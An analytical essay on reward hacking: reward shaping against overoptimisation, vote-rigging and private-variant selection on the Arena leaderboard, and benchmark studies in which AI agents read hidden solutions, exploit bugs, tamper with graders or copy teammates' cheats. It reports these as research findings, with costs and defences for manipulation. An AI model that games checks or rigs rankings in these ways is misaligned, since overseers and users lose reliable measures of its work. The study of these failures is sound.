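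The log-sigmoid ended well behind the sigmoid, although the two flatten in almost the same way above their reference scores. One possible reason is that those reference scores differ. The log-sigmoid's reference is the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, as in the helpfulness experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, while the sigmoid in Preference as Reward uses the scores of ordinary answers. The log-sigmoid therefore flattens at higher scores. If the 85th percentile is one unit above an ordinary answer, the log-sigmoid's slope is about 2.6 times the sigmoid's for an answer 3 units above ordinary.

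### Other models and algorithms

The revised paper tests the sigmoid on four base models, using another set of preference data. It covers three training algorithms that use a reward model, PPO, A2C and GRPO, and one that doesn't, direct preference optimisation, which serves only as a comparison. Like PPO, A2C trains a critic, but it lacks some of PPO's safeguards against large updates. GRPO has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same prompt, as does the algorithm that trained the kernel-writing model CUDA-L1.

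With PPO, training Llama3.1-8B on the unshaped reward led to gaming and then collapse, while the sigmoid run stayed steady. The sigmoid made little difference for Qwen3-4B-Base. The next table gives approximate win rates at the end of training, or a description where the paper doesn't give a figure.

| Base model | A2C, unshaped | A2C, sigmoid | GRPO, unshaped | GRPO, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
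| Gemma2-2B | 0.40 | 0.74 | stable | stable |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | small improvement | slight late decline | slight late decline |
| Llama3.1-8B | stable | stable | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | little improvement | little improvement | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The large benefits with A2C come from two models whose unshaped runs collapsed. With GRPO, the sigmoid clearly helped only Llama3.1-8B, and that model's win rate still fell as the score kept rising. Direct preference optimisation reached 0.74 on the same model.

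GRPO partly undoes the flattening because it subtracts each group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Linear transformations such as min-max scaling therefore have no effect. Suppose two answers in a group of four have centred scores of 5 and the other two have scores of 6. The sigmoid shrinks the difference between them from 1 to 0.004, but after GRPO's rescaling the two pairs are 2 standard deviations apart either way. The sigmoid still has an effect when the scores in a group are far apart. For a group with scores of 0, 3 and 6, it reduces the gap between the top two answers from 1.2 standard deviations to 0.2. But a saturating reward offers little protection under GRPO once a model inflates all its answers to a prompt by similar amounts.

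Saturation cannot help with best-of-n sampling from a single reward model, because any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the highest-scoring answer unchanged.

### Weaker incentives or steadier training?

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's success to the critic, whose task is easier when rewards vary less. They prove that if each reward during an answer lies between −1 and 1 and a discount factor γ below 1 applies to later rewards, the variance of the total is at most 1/(1 − γ)². This bound is loose, at 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The sigmoid reward by itself lies between 0 and 1, which gives a simpler and more informative bound of 1/4 on its variance.

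Some of the evidence supports this explanation. In the A2C run with Gemma2-2B, the raw score first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which looks like gaming. The score then dropped to about 1.7, and the win rate ended at 0.40. Gaming raises the score, so this drop was a training failure, and preventing it gives little evidence about the cost of gaming.

Steadier rewards can't be the whole explanation, though. Mean-std scaling also keeps the reward variance nearly constant, yet it ended with a win rate of 0.03%.

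The good result for min-max scaling suggests a third explanation. Dividing every reward by 20 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the weight of the KL penalty by 20. Min-max scaling may therefore have worked mainly by shrinking rewards relative to the penalty. The sigmoid also shrinks differences in reward, since its slope never exceeds a quarter. Only the results from the second pass through the data and the slow-starting function suggest that saturation itself helps. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the sigmoid with a linear reward that has the same slope at the start, using an algorithm that neither trains a critic nor rescales the rewards.

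### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A reward that flattens at the top gives a model little incentive to turn a good answer into an excellent one, and a hard ceiling gives it none. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore requires rewards under GRPO to vary whenever answers differ in quality, because a group in which every answer reaches the ceiling provides no learning signal.

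Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, using methods that steer a fixed model's choice of words towards higher scores. With one method, the average score was 2.95 before steering, 3.10 with the raw reward and 2.96 with a hard ceiling, which removed almost all of the gain. With another, the ceiling raised the score slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29. The scores come from the same reward model that guided the steering, so they don't measure the ceiling's effect on quality.

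Wang, Lin and colleagues also prove that the best bounded reward is flat on both sides of a threshold. They assume that the designer knows the true value of each answer, that rewards must lie between 0 and B, and that the model maximises reward minus β times its KL divergence. Under these assumptions, the best reward is B for every answer whose true value is above the threshold and 0 for every answer below it. The threshold equals the average true value of the answers the model gives after optimising this reward.

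Suppose four equally likely answers have values of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the reward can at most double an answer's relative probability, the average value is highest, at 1.83, when the top two answers get the full reward and the others get none. If it can quadruple the probability, the average is highest, at 2.14, when only the best answer is rewarded. Making the reward flat above a threshold does little harm if the threshold rises as the model can move further, but a low fixed ceiling gives good and excellent answers the same reward.

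In practice, they replace the step with a sigmoid around a threshold estimated from ten sampled answers to each prompt. This raised the average score to 3.37 with the first method and 3.40 with the second. GPT-4 judged the answers at least as good as those from the raw reward in about 67% of comparisons, but this counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%. They also found that mean-std scaling sometimes did worse than no steering and that min-max scaling was inconsistent, possibly because one extreme score squeezes all the others together. These results independently support bounded rewards, but they don't replicate the PPO experiments, because no model was trained on the reward.

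The same theory gives a limit on how far a bounded reward can move a model under a KL penalty. After subtracting the penalty, the best policy must score at least as well as the reference policy, so its penalty, β times the KL divergence, can't exceed its gain in reward. With Preference as Reward, the reference policy averages 0.5 and no policy can score above 1, so the divergence is at most 0.5/β. This limit is 10 nats for β = 0.05 but 100 nats for β = 0.005, so the ceiling on the reward gives little protection if the penalty is too weak.

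Whether to flatten the top depends on how well the reward model ranks the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* explains why errors among those answers do the most harm. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of an answer by e^(u/β), where u is the answer's rank by score, from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1, 63% of the policy's answers come from the top tenth of the ranking and less than 1% from the bottom half. A reward model's errors elsewhere therefore matter little as long as it ranks the top tenth correctly. Flattening the reward loses little when the model ranks the top tenth badly, because distinguishing between those answers would mostly amplify errors.

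Designers can also improve how a reward ranks answers instead of flattening the reward. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. *Chasing the Tail* reports that such rewards often give the top answers the same score. The researchers asked a language model to compare strong answers and add criteria that separated them. For a patient with serious symptoms, one new criterion required the answer to mention that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

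| Rubric | Accuracy, stronger answers | Accuracy, weaker answers | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of strong answers | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four more varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the rubric and a judge model, GPT-4.1, ranked the same answer higher. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, which may have increased the agreement. Ties count as errors, so a rubric with accuracy below 50% does not necessarily rank worse than chance. The win rates compare models trained on the rubrics with a stronger model. In longer training runs, models trained on the refined rubrics also began to overoptimise later.

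When each rubric criterion is worth a fixed number of points, answers that meet quite different criteria can get the same reward. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) instead estimate an answer's overall quality from which criteria it passes and fails, allowing some criteria to be more informative than others, as examiners do with test questions. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised performance on hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science by 2.8 to 5.6 points, and the average over four test sets by 1.7 points.

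### Cheap exploits below the ceiling

A saturating reward reduces the gain from large score inflation but not from small inflation. Suppose a useless answer has a centred score of 6 and a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, while an ordinary answer has a centred score of 0. To keep the useless answer from becoming more likely than the ordinary one, the KL penalty needs a weight of at least 0.43 with the raw score, but only 0.036 with the sigmoid. At those weights, a real improvement of one unit multiplies an answer's odds by 10 under the raw score and by about 600 under the sigmoid. The sigmoid therefore contains the extreme exploit while leaving a much stronger incentive for moderate improvements, but it rewards a trick that adds one unit of false score just as strongly as a real improvement of that size.

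Models can do a lot of gaming below a reward's ceiling. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubric rewards between 0 and 1, with another language model checking each criterion. They measured gaming as the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that three stronger models all rejected. With a weak checker, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions.

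The rising share under the weak checker suggests that real improvements became scarce faster than false ones. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, that model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The checkers mostly made ordinary mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, and the mix of mistakes hardly changed during training. The model could apparently reuse the same few weaknesses on one criterion after another, so the reward's ceiling did little to make each use harder.

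A strong checker didn't solve the problem of omissions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the starting model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The way a rubric adds up its criteria can also make it easy to game. Suppose a critical criterion is worth 3 points and nine minor ones are worth 1 each. An answer that meets only the minor ones gets 9 points out of 12, while one that meets the critical criterion and five minor ones gets 8. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that models learned to make this trade. They covered more criteria, but their answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on separate criteria from physicians. Grouping criteria into sets that an answer must satisfy together improved appropriateness without reducing coverage.

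A ceiling protects against rare extreme scores only if it applies to each answer. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but that applying a sigmoid to the average score does not. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy that scored above a million on one answer in 10,000 raised its average by 200 with a KL divergence of only 0.0017 nats from the reference policy. A sigmoid of that average is almost exactly 1, so improving the other answers would add almost nothing to the reward and would increase the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If the sigmoid applies to each answer before averaging, the same change raises the average reward by at most 0.0001.

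## Model leaderboards: what a rating point costs in votes and in private trials

Language model leaderboards also use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two reward scores into a chance of winning, to turn people's votes into ratings. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, two unnamed models answer a user's prompt, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The operators compute the ratings that best fit all the votes so far. A model rated R points above another has odds of 10^(R/400) to 1 of beating it, so it wins 64% of the time with a 100-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

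### What false votes buy

Suppose a model has n honest votes, all against one pooled opponent whose rating stays fixed, and has won a share p of them. Its odds of winning are its wins divided by its losses. Each false vote in its favour adds a win and leaves the (1 − p)n losses unchanged. Raising the rating by Δ points multiplies the odds by 10^(Δ/400), so it takes

(1 − p) · n · (odds after − odds before)

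false votes. The table shows the result for p = 0.5 and n = 3,000, where the odds start at 1.

| Gain in points | Odds after | False votes | Votes for one further point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 500 | 12 |
| 100 | 1.78 | 1,170 | 15 |
| 200 | 3.16 | 3,240 | 27 |
| 400 | 10 | 13,500 | 86 |

This is only an illustration, because real models face many opponents, whose ratings also shift. The number of votes needed is a convex function of the rating gain, but it is nearly linear for small gains. The first point takes about 9 votes, and after a gain of 10 points the next one takes only 6% more. A model may need just a few points to move up a place, so the convexity gives little protection where the competition is close. The number of votes needed is also proportional to the number of honest votes, so new models are the easiest to promote.

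### Simulated attacks

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard that held about 1.7 million real votes. They assumed the attacker could recognise the target model's answers with 95% accuracy and voted only when the target seemed to be one of the two models shown. Most prompts brought up two other models, so each false vote took roughly 65 prompts.

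| Change of place | Honest votes for or against the model | False votes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

By the formula above, with p = 0.5, the 322 votes that moved the fifth model up one place were worth about 2 rating points, and the 3,127 that took it to the top were worth about 21. The four places took 322, 2,045, 442 and 318 votes in turn. The number of votes needed to gain a place depends on the gap to the next model, so it can vary irregularly from one place to the next even when the number needed is convex in rating points.

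Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, ran similar simulations and counted every pair of answers the attacker saw. One strategy used only the pairs that included the target model. The other used every pair, because the operators fit all the ratings together and a vote on any two models slightly shifts the other models' ratings. The table shows the average number of places gained by models that started around 92nd.

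| Pairs seen | Voting only on the target model | Voting on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

With the second strategy, each of the first 5 places gained took 1,000 pairs, and each of the next 17 took about 2,600. With the first strategy, the number of pairs needed per place stayed roughly constant or fell. Models near the top were harder to move, and none of the top-ten models tested gained more than three places.

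Far fewer votes can matter when two models are nearly tied. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the most influential votes in a sample of 57,477 from Arena. Adding 9 votes, removing 5 or reversing 3 was enough to change the top model. They also tried a stricter test, in which one model overtakes another only if their confidence intervals no longer overlap, so inflating a score slightly gains nothing. Overtaking under this test required 13 times as many changes on average across several datasets.

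### What the votes cost in money

Huang and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into a fixed cost for learning to recognise the target model, a cost per account and a cost per prompt. With no defences, accounts and prompts cost almost nothing, and the fixed cost is at most $440 in their setup. The attacker pays the fixed cost once, whether the model rises one place or ten.

If the leaderboard counted only votes on prompts that nobody had used before, each prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20. Moving the second model to the top would then cost about $99,000, and moving the fifth there about $453,000. Limiting the number of votes per account would raise these costs further. These defences make each vote more expensive, but the price per vote stays about the same however many the attacker casts, so the convexity still comes entirely from the rating formula. Huang and colleagues expect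 developers to recognise, and so promote, their own models more easily than outsiders could.

Arena had bot protection and limits on voting before the study. The operators, some of whom are co-authors, knew of no real attempt to manipulate the rankings at the time.

Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes for a model if the existing ratings make it a clear underdog. At the filter's strictest setting, an attacker who voted on 20,000 pairs gained six places instead of ten. But if the favourite in a pair wins 75% of honest votes, the filter discards the other 25%, which distorts the ratings even when nobody is cheating.

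### Publishing the best of many private trials

Developers can raise a rating without false votes by testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta on Arena before the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

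As with best-of-n sampling, each further trial adds less than the one before. The gain is larger when the variants' scores differ more. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in the text of their paper, but a summary box gives about 100 points from 10. The 50-point figure implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If the variants were identical, their scores would differ only by chance, and the standard deviation would be about 6 points after 3,000 votes. The table gives the expected gain in each case, assuming normally distributed scores.

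| Variants tested | Gain if identical | Gain with a 27-point standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 23 |
| 10 | 10 | 41 |
| 20 | 12 | 50 |
| 27 | 13 | 54 |
| 50 | 14 | 60 |

Arena's operators replied on its website that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. They estimated the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the figure for identical variants, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, they also planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. But if the original 3,000 votes still count, 2,000 new ones reduce a bias of 14 points only to about 9.

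Singh and colleagues also ran two small tests on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, well within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. That difference is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not all chance.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as inflation. The operators consider it a legitimate improvement to choose a variant that really does win more votes. This is reasonable if the rating is meant to measure what Arena's users prefer. But if readers take it as a measure of general quality, choosing variants for their appeal to those users can inflate it, and new votes will not correct the error. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that the operators' first reply ignored the main problem, that companies can quietly withdraw the variants that score badly.

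Singh and colleagues recommend limiting private variants, for example to three at a time, and publishing every score. A limit of three still allows a gain of 23 points, compared with 54 for 27 variants (last column of the table), because the first few trials add the most. Publishing every score would help more, because readers could see how many variants a company had tried and subtract the gain expected from chance, much as Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician subtracts predictable manipulation.

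### Training on Arena's questions

Private trials also let developers collect the prompts that users send to their models. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of Arena and other data to measure how much such data helps. An AI judge compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users. The third column shows the win rates converted into rating points with Arena's formula.

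| Arena data in training | Win rate | Lead over Llama, in points | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data also had diminishing returns here. The first 30% of Arena data added 154 points and the next 40% added about 50. But to expect the same total gain of 204 points from selection alone, with a standard deviation of 27 points, a developer would have to test more than a trillion variants. Selection can only find the best existing variant, whereas training can improve all of them before the developer selects one. A gain from training also doesn't fade as new votes arrive.

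The operators object that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and no human votes, so the result may not apply to Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. This is weak reassurance, because a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for models trained on this kind of prompt. It is also unclear how much of the gain is false, because Arena's prompts come from real users, who benefit from better answers. The flat MMLU scores suggest the model did not gain knowledge, but a multiple-choice test cannot show whether its answers to open questions improved.

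### Betting on the rankings

People can now make money from a model's rating by betting on it, without having a model of their own. In November 2024, the betting exchange Kalshi opened a market on the best AI model, as measured by Arena (Hiner, 2025, *Prediction markets*). *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) reported about $20 million of trading on AI markets in August 2025 and described a bettor who made $10,000 in a few hours.

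In June 2026, Polymarket Explorer, which tracks the betting site Polymarket, listed $1.83 million of trading on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month. It listed another $500,000 of trading on whether the next Claude Mythos model's first Arena score would be at least 1,520, 1,530, 1,540 or 1,550. Final prices imply that the score was in the 1,530s.

The contracts on the best model pay out on first place in Arena's text ranking at a set time, as DeFi Rate explains, with no allowance for statistical uncertainty. The rules of one June market, listed on Polymarket Explorer, break any remaining tie by the alphabetical order of the models' names. A single point can therefore decide a bet, just as it could decide whether a New York student passed an exam. Bettors can also profit by pushing a model down the ranking. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, doing this to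 the top model took 557 votes.

A profit of $10,000 would easily cover the $440 cost of attacking an undefended leaderboard, but not the $99,000 cost of moving the second model to the top when every prompt has to be new. New models are more vulnerable. At $2.20 per prompt, $10,000 pays for about 4,500 prompts, which yield about 70 false votes. Those would add 8 points to a model with 3,000 honest votes, which could be enough to cross one of the ten-point thresholds. The amounts traded overstate the incentive to manipulate, though, because a manipulator can win only what other people are willing to stake at the current price.

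Betting has also spread to leaderboards that don't use votes. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a news report in Chinese, describes a Kalshi contract on which company will lead LiveBench's coding table on December 31, 2026. LiveBench regularly rewrites its programming problems so that models can't rely on memorised answers, but developers may still be able to train on similar problems and release whichever variant does best. In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the best OpenAI model by 85.99 to 83.94, a gap small enough that testing a few extra variants might close it.

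## Tests with planted loopholes: how often models cheat as cheating gets harder

A leaderboard rating rises one point at a time, but many tests of AI agents have only two results. An agent asked to repair a program passes if the program passes its tests, and fails otherwise. Developers often train models on the same kind of reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A trick that produces a false pass earns the whole reward at once. The gaming cost is therefore fixed, as it was for the step-counting gadget, and can't rise with further inflation because the score is already at its maximum.

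Researchers can measure how often a model cheats as the fixed cost grows. They plant a known loophole in a test, vary the effort needed to use it, and record the hack rate, which is the share of runs in which the model uses the loophole.

The resulting curve measures how much effort the model will make to cheat. Suppose a model will take up to T steps to cheat in each run, and T is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across runs. The hack rate is then 80% if the loophole takes 2 steps, 50% if it takes 5 and 20% if it takes 8. As with the pass mark in New York's exams, the curve provides little evidence about convexity.

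### Hiding the answer to a word game

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in TextArena, a public collection of text-based games. Models playing the games could also open files in a simulated file system. Some files contained the solution to a game, source code with a deliberate bug, or an opponent's private instructions. The software recorded a hack whenever a model read the solution or used the bug, so nobody had to judge the model's behaviour afterwards.

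One experiment used Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word. The researchers hid a file containing the word at six levels of difficulty.

| Level | Where the solution is |
|---|---|
| 0 | In the starting folder, and the prompt says where |
| 1 | In the starting folder, among other files |
| 2 | One folder down |
| 3 | Two folders down, with decoys at each level |
| 4 | In a larger set of folders with more decoys |
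| 5 | As at level 4, but encrypted, with the key in another folder |

Five models ran 30 times at each level. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the hack rate fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run at level 0 and never at the higher levels.

The sudden drop for Qwen and Kimi is probably due to more than the extra effort. Going from level 0 to level 1 adds only one command, to list the files. It also removes the sentence that tells the model where the solution is, which a model could take as permission to look. The game's standard prompt doesn't forbid reading other files.

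At the higher levels, a model that searches for the file without finding it counts as honest, so the falling hack rates don't separate runs in which the model didn't search from runs in which it searched and failed. Roth and colleagues add that a model may sometimes open a file out of curiosity rather than to cheat.

They also compared 12 models on 21 games and four kinds of loophole. Each model played every game in five series of three. For some of the models, the table shows the share of series with at least one hack.

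| Model | Read the solution | Used a bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Inserted text into the opponent's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12% | 50% | 28.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

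Qwen never looked for the hidden word in Wordle unless it was told where the word was, but it did read hidden solutions in some of these games. The last two columns also suggest that effort is only one influence on how often models cheat. Models used the file with the opponent's instructions more than four times as often as the file that changes the opponent's prompt, even though both are in the same folder and equally easy to find.

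### When honest work gets harder

Models also cheat more when the honest route becomes harder and the loophole stays the same. Roth and colleagues cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle with up to 50 moves instead of 5. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with each increase in difficulty. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced but did not eliminate them. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the same method to programming tasks, partly to test whether a warning also prevents exploits it doesn't mention.

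Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how difficulty affects cheating on longer technical tasks. The agents had to process data and train a model on it, trace a fault through server logs, speed up a program, or rebuild a dataset from fragments. Thaman left in weaknesses that are common in public benchmarks, such as grading scripts that the agent can read, and added no special loopholes. A program searched the log of each run for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with the grader and faking the results of earlier steps. A manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three errors, all false alarms.

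Each task had a standard and a hard version. The hard version had up to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. The table shows the hack rates for all 13 models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
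| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The average hack rate doubled, from 4.6% to 9.2%. The amount of honest work also roughly doubled, from a median of 12 tool calls per successful run to 23. The rise from zero for the two Claude 4.5 models could be chance, but it is very unlikely that every model's rate rose by chance.

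These results fit a simple comparison. Suppose a win is worth 1 and we measure effort in the same units. Honest play takes 0.1 of effort and wins 90% of the time, for a net gain of 0.8, while cheating takes 0.3 and always wins, for a net gain of 0.7, so honest play is better. If the honest chance of winning falls to 30%, its net gain falls to 0.2, and cheating is the worse choice only if it takes more than 0.8 of effort. A loophole that takes a fixed amount of effort to exploit may therefore deter cheating on an easy test but not on a hard one.

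In Thaman's tests, the hard versions changed both the chance of success and the amount of work, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Some agents did mention effort directly in their written reasoning. One decided to look for precomputed summaries because that would be quicker than scanning the raw logs.

### Hardening the test

Thaman also tried four defences, separately and together.

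| Defence | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| A protected grader that accepts only strictly formatted output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

With all four defences in place, the agents completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% without them. If each defence had removed its share of the hacks independently, 1.3% would have remained, so the defences seem to cover mostly different exploits. Some of them close loopholes completely rather than making them take more work to exploit, so the drop to 0.8% doesn't only reflect how models respond to added effort.

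Making agents complete several steps did not deter cheating. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, with later steps depending on earlier results. The hack rate was low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off or fell slightly. Step 5 is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. Thaman thinks this explains the jump, because the agent can no longer confirm that its honest work is good enough.

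Chain length and hidden grading change together here, so the explanation remains a conjecture. There were also only five chains of each length per model, so the average hack rate of 8.1% at length 5 represents about five chains out of 65.

### Learning to use a leaked answer

The models in these experiments had already finished training. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model can learn from its cheating. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each prompt leaked the correct answer.

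To make the leak harder to use, they replaced the answer with a calculation. The prompt might contain 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. They compared a direct hint with calculations of one, two and three steps. With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps. Each extra step in the calculation slowed this down, but in all four conditions the reward ended close to 1.

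Each problem came with a different calculation, so the model had to make the effort every time. This still didn't deter it, because three steps of arithmetic are much easier than a hard mathematics problem, and the reward did not subtract anything for effort. Penalizing the model for each word of reasoning would probably increase cheating, since the honest solution usually takes more words than the hint.

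To use the harder hints, the model had to write out the calculation in its reasoning, so a second model that read the reasoning could catch the cheating. This monitor mostly missed the use of direct hints. Requiring more effort for an exploit can therefore help indirectly, by making the exploit easier to detect and punish.

### Deterrence and delay

Making a loophole harder to exploit seems to deter a finished model from cheating within a single task, but under continued training it may only delay the cheating. A finished model has a limited number of steps and whatever habits it learned earlier, so it may not find a well-hidden loophole or may stop looking. Continued training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so if the model finds the loophole in even a small share of its attempts, cheating becomes more common.

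Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of using an exploit by 1.5. An exploit with starting odds of 1 in 10 reaches even odds after about 6 rounds. One with starting odds of 1 in 10,000 is a thousand times rarer but takes only about four times as long, or 23 rounds.

Delaying an exploit is enough to prevent it if training ends before the model ever tries it. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of using the exploit on each attempt, and training consists of 10,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that it never does. But the chance per attempt is likely to grow as the model becomes more capable, and longer training gives it more attempts.

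Thaman's table also lists hack rates on standard tasks of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both models started from the same base model, but developers trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

A model that remembers earlier games can spread the fixed cost of a hack over many uses without any training. Roth and colleagues had three models each play 20 series of ten Wordle games and let them remember earlier games. The models often played several games before their first hack, but once they had hacked, they almost always did so again. Some series may have been more prone to hacking from the start, which would explain part of the pattern. But Gemini's written reasoning shows it planning to try the previous game's method again.

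Cheating repeatedly can take much less effort per game than cheating once. Suppose finding the file takes 20 commands, and revealing each new word then takes one more. Cheating in a single game takes 21 commands, but cheating in ten games takes 30, an average of 3 per game.

One agent can also spare others the work of finding a cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

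### Making the effort recur

If an exploit is easy to repeat, a designer can try to make each use require new work, most obviously by using fresh tests. Fresh tests make a stored answer useless, but they protect less well against a method that works on any test of the same kind. In Thaman's experiment, randomising the intermediate results lowered the hack rate by only a fifth, the smallest effect of the four defences.

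Vaid's agents also carried cheating over to new problems. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if the earlier record had shown a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had been empty.

The available evidence gives little reason to expect that varied training environments will prevent cheating, even if an exploit works in only a few of them. Wang and colleagues put leaked answers in about a quarter of the training problems in one experiment and gave half of the problems a faulty grader in another. A smaller Qwen model learned to cheat in both. The problems without a loophole did not discourage this, because the model could solve them normally and still use the loophole in the others.

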